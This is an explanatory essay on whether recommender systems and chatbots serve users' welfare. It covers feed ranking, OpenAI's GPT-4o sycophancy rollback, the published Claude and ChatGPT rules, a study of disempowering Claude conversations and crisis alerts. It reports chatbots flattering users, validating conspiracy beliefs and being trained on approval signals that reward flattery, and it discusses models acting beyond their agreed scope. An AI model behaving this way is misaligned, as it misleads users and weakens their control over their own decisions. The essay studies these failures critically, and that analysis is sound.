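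The published results mostly concern these overrides. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. When it demoted borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The post gave no comparable figure for the star ratings' effect on regret or anything else. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns about the recommender, disputes that satisfaction is the goal, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers as evidence that YouTube still puts engagement first.

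YouTube viewers can press "Not interested" on a recommendation they don't want. In a survey of 300 American adults, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44 per cent did not know the button existed. Those who knew about it mostly used it and rated it modestly effective, at 3.4 out of 5. But when the researchers tested ways to clear unwanted topics from an account, the recommendations beside a playing video barely changed.

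### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. OpenAI wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, and it described ChatGPT's broader purpose as helping people explore ideas and make decisions. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

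During training, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful, and adjusts the model towards answers with higher scores. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

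As an invented example, suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 3 points on the main signal, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 2. The candid answer still wins by a point if either new signal is added alone, but loses by a point if both are added. A team that tested the changes one at a time would have seen no problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automated tests covered areas such as maths, coding and chat performance, and none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

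Unlike the public evidence on Facebook's change, the trial with users had a comparison group. It failed because it measured approval. Cheng and colleagues later found in experiments that people rate sycophantic answers more highly, so a trial of this kind would tend to favour a flattering model however many people took part.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook had needed two years to change part of its formula for some topics. One likely reason OpenAI moved faster is that people could post ChatGPT's absurd compliments publicly, while nobody can easily show that their feed has become angrier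 than it would otherwise have been.

Individual users could already object by pressing thumbs-down or by writing instructions for how ChatGPT should behave. But the ratings were part of the problem, since users who enjoyed the flattery could press thumbs-up. Public complaints worked because staff were willing to treat them as better evidence than the test results.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the days after the rollback, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose among several default personalities, and test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when users in a trial liked the model. This last promise is the most important because it lets human judgement override the measure.

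### Feed ranking in 2026

Companies still use the method that came out of the Facebook and YouTube episodes, which is to predict survey answers and add the predictions to the ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the current version for Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main recommender's existing predictions. Videos with a high predicted score then get a modest boost, and those with a low score move down.

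Under Meta's older rules, viewers said that only 48 per cent of the videos marked as matching their interests did so. The new model raised this to 63 per cent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Meta did not report whether users were better off. Asking whether a video matches someone's interests is also narrower than asking whether a post was worth their time, because gossip can interest people and still waste their time.

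Social media feeds still rank posts mainly by engagement. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the company adds quality signals to a formula in which engagement still dominates. The code that X, formerly Twitter, published for its feed in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. The same article reports that better AI recommendations increased time on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. In early 2018, Zuckerberg had told investors that a related change to video reduced use by 50 million hours a day, and he presented the reduction as a sign that people's time was well spent.

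### Letting people steer

Users could instead tell the recommender what they want, but Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley who joined Iyer in the interview with Hendrix, says only one or two per cent of people use the controls platforms offer. Threads, Meta's text-based network, now lets users write requests to its algorithm in plain language. Each request lasts three days, which suits a short-term interest, such as following a basketball final, better than a lasting goal, such as being less angry.

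People also find it hard to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a network that allows custom feeds. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about details they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description and the rest had no preference. People who received similar advice in writing, without an interview, were almost evenly split. The interview questions therefore helped on balance, though they led to a worse feed for some people.

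Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they scroll through YouTube's short videos. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, it suggests a rule to avoid such clips, which the person can accept or ignore. It also asks about borderline clips, such as whether one on human culture counts as the science facts a person requested. YouTube's recommender learns from behaviour, so Compass steers it by simulating the behaviour of someone with the stated preferences. It also removes and inserts videos directly.

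In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some used Compass and the others used a version in which they stated their preferences and started each adjustment themselves.

| | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 59% | 21% |

The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use. With so few participants, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference in the first row is hard to dismiss. People almost never revised their preferences unprompted but did so about once a day when prompted, so a lack of revisions is poor evidence that someone is content with a feed.

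Compass asks the user to confirm a rule and then applies it to hundreds of videos, so it needs far fewer questions than a system that asks about each one. The calendar assistant could likewise notice that its user has declined three dinners and ask whether she wants a general rule about weeknights. But the system also chooses which rules to suggest, so a user who accepts every suggestion may end up with preferences that are largely the designer's.

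These trials measured whether people got the feed they asked for. It would take a longer study to find out whether they were glad of it months later. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes such a study, designed by academics with Meta, in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

### The missing comparison groups

Almost everything known about the three products comes from company publications or leaks. Both are selective, because companies have reasons to describe their successes, and leakers and journalists have reasons to pick alarming documents. Facebook announced a benefit to well-being from its 2018 change, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it occurred. Partnership on AI considers the lack of any public evaluation the change's biggest weakness.

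In February 2018 a Facebook researcher switched off the feed's ranking almost entirely for 0.05 per cent of users, according to a leaked report described in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Those users engaged less and hid 50 per cent more posts, but Facebook earned more from them. This is some evidence that ranking also serves users, who apparently liked the unranked feed less. In 2019 Facebook removed quality signals, such as predictions of clickbait, from some people's feeds. Stray told Hendrix that these people eventually used the platform less. Iyer added that the benefit of keeping such signals takes about two years to show, so a manager who judged them after one quarter might well have removed them.

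Outsiders can sometimes build a comparison group themselves. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, most of them saw one of five alternative rankings, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. The others saw the platforms' usual order.

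On average, the alternative rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. Participants also spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 20 more on X. Whether a company judged the rankings a success would have depended on whether it tracked only hostility or only users' experiences.

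The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the platforms on their phones saw the ordinary ranking there. Only the platforms could run the same trial inside their apps.

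## The record of deployed chatbots: written rules, real conversations and crisis alerts

Facebook's users learned from a leak how its points system worked. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for what ChatGPT and Claude should do when a user's wishes and welfare seem to conflict. Researchers have begun to measure how far chatbots leave people in charge of their own decisions. Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems likely to harm themselves.

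### What the rules ask of a chatbot

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour the company tries to train into its chatbot, Claude. Its main authors, Askell and Carlsmith, want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, but without being paternalistic. If someone mentions that their boss will fire them unless some code works, Claude might consider whether to address their stress too. If the user wants to fix the code in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. Claude can also express concern about a legal but very dangerous hobby, but the decision belongs to the user.

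Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish good from bad dependence, and accept any reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who turns to Claude for emotional support may need other people in their life too. This test is sensible, but Claude has to guess what the person would think on reflection. Infante and colleagues' doubt that such idealised preferences always exist applies here too.

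Claude should also meet a higher standard when it does something nobody requested. Askell and Carlsmith compare two financial advisers who put a client's money into bad investments, and blame the one who did so spontaneously more than the one who followed the client's instructions. An assistant that cancelled a farewell dinner on its own initiative would be like the first adviser.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, sets firmer limits on unrequested action. Under the October 2025 version, a model helping someone with a difficult colleague can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague itself. For longer tasks, the model and the user agree on what the model may do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay within this scope even when going beyond it "seems to be in the user's best interest". Even if its estimate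 of the user's welfare is good, it can only propose a wider scope and wait for approval.

In one example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London, and the model first confirms the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. In another, a user wants to clear out old emails. The model offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive old promotions instead of deleting them so the user can recover anything removed by mistake.

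OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to these rules, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes describe new guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises, but no change to the limits on acting without being asked.

### Judgement, rules and a flight to Iceland

The two companies differ more in method than in what they want for users. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting rules, because a rule can fail in unforeseen cases and can teach a model the wrong lesson. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They accept that judgement is less predictable than rules, and keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms.

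OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions, in which its own fixed rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what they considered good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. It adds that the public can debate a written rule, whereas a bare instruction to be helpful and safe would leave every hard decision to the model.

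That is a good argument for publishing rules, but applying them still takes judgement. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI wants the model to recognise signs of mania, encourage the user to rest and suggest talking to a professional or someone they trust. It criticises a response that only lists flights. Flying to Iceland is legal and usually harmless, so the recommended answer depends on an estimate of the user's state of mind based on four sentences. This is paternalistic, but only mildly, because the user can find a flight elsewhere in a minute.

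OpenAI also sets a threshold for when the model should speak up unasked. If a user on a video call leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view, the model should say nothing until black smoke appears, and then warn them. When a user reports a stranger lingering outside their home, the model should tell them to call the emergency services. OpenAI gives the label "Overstepping" to an answer in which the model contacts the police itself.

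Either company's rules would probably protect the calendar user's dinner on Thursday. The difference between the rules would matter more in conversation, where Anthropic leaves Claude more room to decide how often to mention her sleep. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios based on its rules and reports that compliance has improved, though it says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

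### Users who hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. They call this disempowerment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

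They are concerned about people who let a chatbot decide what is true, who is in the right or what to do about matters that depend on their own values. They do not treat all deference as harmful. Patients reasonably treat doctors as authorities, and people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have GPS.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking whether to send a message now would count as mild, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life as severe. The system then grouped similar cases and wrote summaries, so the researchers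 could study patterns without reading people's conversations.

| What the system looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

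These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. An assistant's advice on dinners, friends and rest would fall into the first group.

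In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, sometimes with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. These conversations could run to more than 100 exchanges, and the users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had written and felt that the words had not been theirs. In another pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought.

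### How far to trust the rates

The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would count as agreement. Even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of something rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent it found for distorted beliefs.

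Other errors would make the rates too low. The first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs of a problem. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may also never return to tell it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for people who were actually affected are probably too low.

They also looked at conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025. This might reflect changes in the models, in how much people trusted them or in which users left ratings, but the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

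Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to rated conversations in general. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with sycophantic answers, but these ratings came from people using a real product for their own purposes. In a separate test on invented prompts, a model trained to score answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. A developer who trained a chatbot on either the ratings or the scores could make the problem worse.

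Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but might also reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A chatbot serves people by handing a decision back if they will later regret giving it up. But if they really want someone else to decide, handing it back may frustrate them, and a designer who insists on it overrules a considered preference. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a thumbs-up alone, so they would need to ask the same people again some weeks later.

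### Whether models ask and whether they decide

Conversation records can show how often problems occur, but each user asks for something different, which makes models hard to compare. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on the same 3,000 simulated requests, covering six kinds of behaviour that help people stay in control of their lives. AI models wrote the requests, checked their quality and scored the answers, deducting points from ten for each fault. The researchers also compared some of the scores with the judgements of 468 people.

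One group of tests measured whether a model asks for clarification when a request leaves out something crucial. A model that asked about a less important detail lost four points. The calendar assistant could make a similar mistake by asking which evening its user would prefer to keep free without finding out that Thursday's dinner is a farewell.

Another group measured whether models leave important decisions to the user. A simulated user asked the model to make a major life choice for them, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. The models consistently declined in early trials, so the researchers made the tests harder by adding reasons why the model should choose, such as the user being too stressed to decide.

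Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency overall, with large differences between developers and behaviours. More capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on a test of whether a model respects unusual values. In that test, a user has to weigh something they care about that seems arbitrary, such as palindromes, against a conventional benefit such as money. Models lost points for steering the user towards the money. Systems that estimate welfare are particularly at risk of this, because they may treat a person's unusual tastes as mistakes.

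The scores depend on contestable views about what helps people. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on reasonable assumptions over a clarifying question, and they discourage treating the benchmark as a ranking or a score to maximise. One could also object to the test of important decisions because the user has already decided to let the model choose. A good answer might give a clear recommendation, explain what it depends on and leave the user to act on it. Each test covers only one exchange, so it can't show whether a model that declines at first gives in after repeated requests.

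### When a "yes" carries little information

A chatbot that can take actions has to decide how often to ask for permission. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Neither company gives an approval rate alongside this guidance, and a rate by itself would be hard to interpret.

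Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 950 are for harmless actions and 50 for harmful ones. Two users both approve all the harmless actions, but one reads the requests more carefully:

| | Harmful actions approved | Approval rate | Chance that an approved action is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 50 | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| Hurried user | 45 of 50 | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Before either user answers, an action has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless. The hurried user's approval raises that chance by only half a percentage point, and approval from someone who agreed to everything would not raise it at all.

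The careful user also approves nearly everything, because most of the agent's proposals are fine. This user catches four in five harmful actions, but a company that saw an approval rate of 96 per cent might conclude that its users had stopped reading. To measure attention, the company would need to know how often people refuse bad requests, which it could find out by including some in a test environment.

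Agreeing on a scope in advance reduces the number of questions. The traveller to London answers one detailed request instead of a dozen small ones, and is more likely to read that request. But a mistake in that one answer affects every booking. OpenAI therefore requires each scope to have a time limit, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new scope.

The calendar user could likewise let her assistant make small changes for a month without asking. It would then ask only about plans that involve other people, and those questions would be rare enough for her to notice.

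### A contact chosen in advance

Asking for permission is less useful in an emergency, when the person's judgement may be impaired and a delay could be dangerous. For these cases OpenAI has built a procedure that combines advance consent with limited action. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user names another adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person must accept within a week.
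2. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious risk.
3. If they detect one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the case, usually aiming to do so in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

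The message tells the contact only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages them to check in. It links to advice on how to have that conversation but includes no details or transcript of the chat. This protects the user's privacy and lets someone who knows them decide what to do next. Without those details, though, the contact can't judge from the message how urgent the situation is.

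Trusted Contact goes further than the opt-in well-being mode that Anderson and colleagues proposed, because the user agrees in advance to a message they may not want when it is sent. The case for following the earlier decision is stronger here than it was for the calendar user's January request, because people name a contact specifically for times when they might not be thinking clearly.

Users can remove their contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw too. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether removing the contact after the warning stops a message that reviewers are still considering. If it does, people in crisis can cancel the arrangement they made for that moment; otherwise, the message may still be sent on the basis of their earlier consent, even though they have now clearly refused. Either choice is defensible, but users should know which one they are agreeing to.

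The procedure is also consistent with OpenAI's rule against a model contacting the police on its own initiative, because the model doesn't decide alone to contact anyone and the user has chosen who would receive the message. But OpenAI's rules for a model don't cover everything the company may do with what a user writes, and the company sometimes acts without this kind of consent. When its monitoring finds possible breaches of its usage policies, human reviewers may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

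### Why a person checks each alert

Human review matters because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose one million people have named a contact, and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500, are at serious risk. The detector recognises 90 per cent of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 1,350 people who are at risk and misses 150. Of the 998,500 who are not at risk, it wrongly flags 1 per cent, or 9,985. The chance that a flagged person is really at risk is

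$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 0.12$$

So almost nine in ten flags would be false alarms, though the detector sounds very accurate. Suppose reviewers then confirm 90 per cent of the correct flags and reject 95 per cent of the false ones:

| Stage | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users with a contact | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
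| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

Review would prevent about 9,490 needless messages to friends and relatives, but would also stop 135 that were needed. All these figures are assumptions, and OpenAI's error rates could be better or worse. The assumed share of people at risk is at least plausible. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. That would be a little over 0.1 per cent of 800 million weekly users, although not everyone who discusses suicide is in danger.

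In this example, review does more good than harm unless the benefit of one needed message outweighs the harm of about 70 needless ones. When a life may be at stake, some people would accept 70 awkward phone calls to get one more warning through. But contacts who receive many false alarms may stop taking any of the messages seriously, including the needed ones. Users might also stop confiding in the chatbot, as Allan might hide his bad nights from a doctor who acted on them. Both effects strengthen the case for review.

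Review doesn't spare wrongly flagged users the warning, because ChatGPT sends it before reviewers look at the case. All 9,985 of them would therefore learn that ChatGPT might contact a friend about them. The warning might only annoy someone who was writing a sad short story, but it might lead someone who was coping by talking about painful feelings to stop talking. But sending it after the review would give people who are really at risk less time to contact someone themselves.

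Reviewing the example's 11,335 flags would also take about 1,890 hours at ten minutes each. If they all arrived in one week, that would be full-time work for 47 reviewers. Hurried reviewers could end up like the user who approves everything. The table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. If both misread the same dark joke, the second check would add less than it appears to.

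### Finding the setting

Trusted Contact is an opt-in feature, so it protects only people who know about it. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never received a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened an account for the story saw no mention of it while signing up. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice service about it, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. After Chatterjee corrected it, the chatbot confirmed that the feature existed and said users had to set it up themselves.

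OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

If enrolment were low, raising it would help more people at risk than most improvements to the detector. If only 5 per cent of a million users named a contact, and people at risk did so at the same rate as everyone else, the feature would cover 75 of the 1,500 at risk. With the error rates assumed above, a message would go out for about 61 of them. A perfect detector and perfect reviewers would raise that to 75, while doubling enrolment would raise it to about 122.

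The clinicians NPR interviewed saw some promise in the feature but had reservations. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups had wanted something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

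Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure that the people most in need would use the feature. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name anyone. A trained clinician can help them work out whom to turn to, and Lockman doubted that a chatbot could replace that process. She still thought the feature could offer another route to human support.

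These comments suggest that the timing of the offer matters. OpenAI could require the kind of explicit choice that Thaler and Sunstein discussed by asking every new user at sign-up whether they want to name a contact, with "no" as an easy answer. This would reach people before a crisis without enrolling anyone who didn't want it. It wouldn't solve the problem Lockman describes. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor NPR's report includes evidence on whether the messages help users.

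### Alerts to parents

When OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, parents or guardians could already receive an alert if a teenager's linked account showed signs of acute distress. Those alerts go to parents or guardians because they are responsible for the teenager, whereas Trusted Contact lets an adult choose who will hear about a crisis, including a friend instead of a relative.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) covers everyone from 13 to 17 and bases treating them differently from adults on their developmental needs. Under its principles, a model should put prevention and early intervention first when there is a credible risk, and should refuse to help a teenager conceal harm. Few people would object to telling a parent that a 13-year-old may be in danger, but the case is less clear for someone a few months short of 18, who may have judgement as good as many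 adults'.

A mistaken alert to a parent could also lead to an argument or the loss of the teenager's phone. An adult may be able to laugh off a mistaken message to a sympathetic friend they

chose as their contact, but a teenager can't choose their parents. Even a correct alert could make things worse if the distress comes from conflict or abuse at home. OpenAI's principles for teenagers encourage models to involve other trusted adults and professionals as well as parents. Letting a teenager name one of these adults in advance would give them some of the choice that Trusted Contact gives adults.
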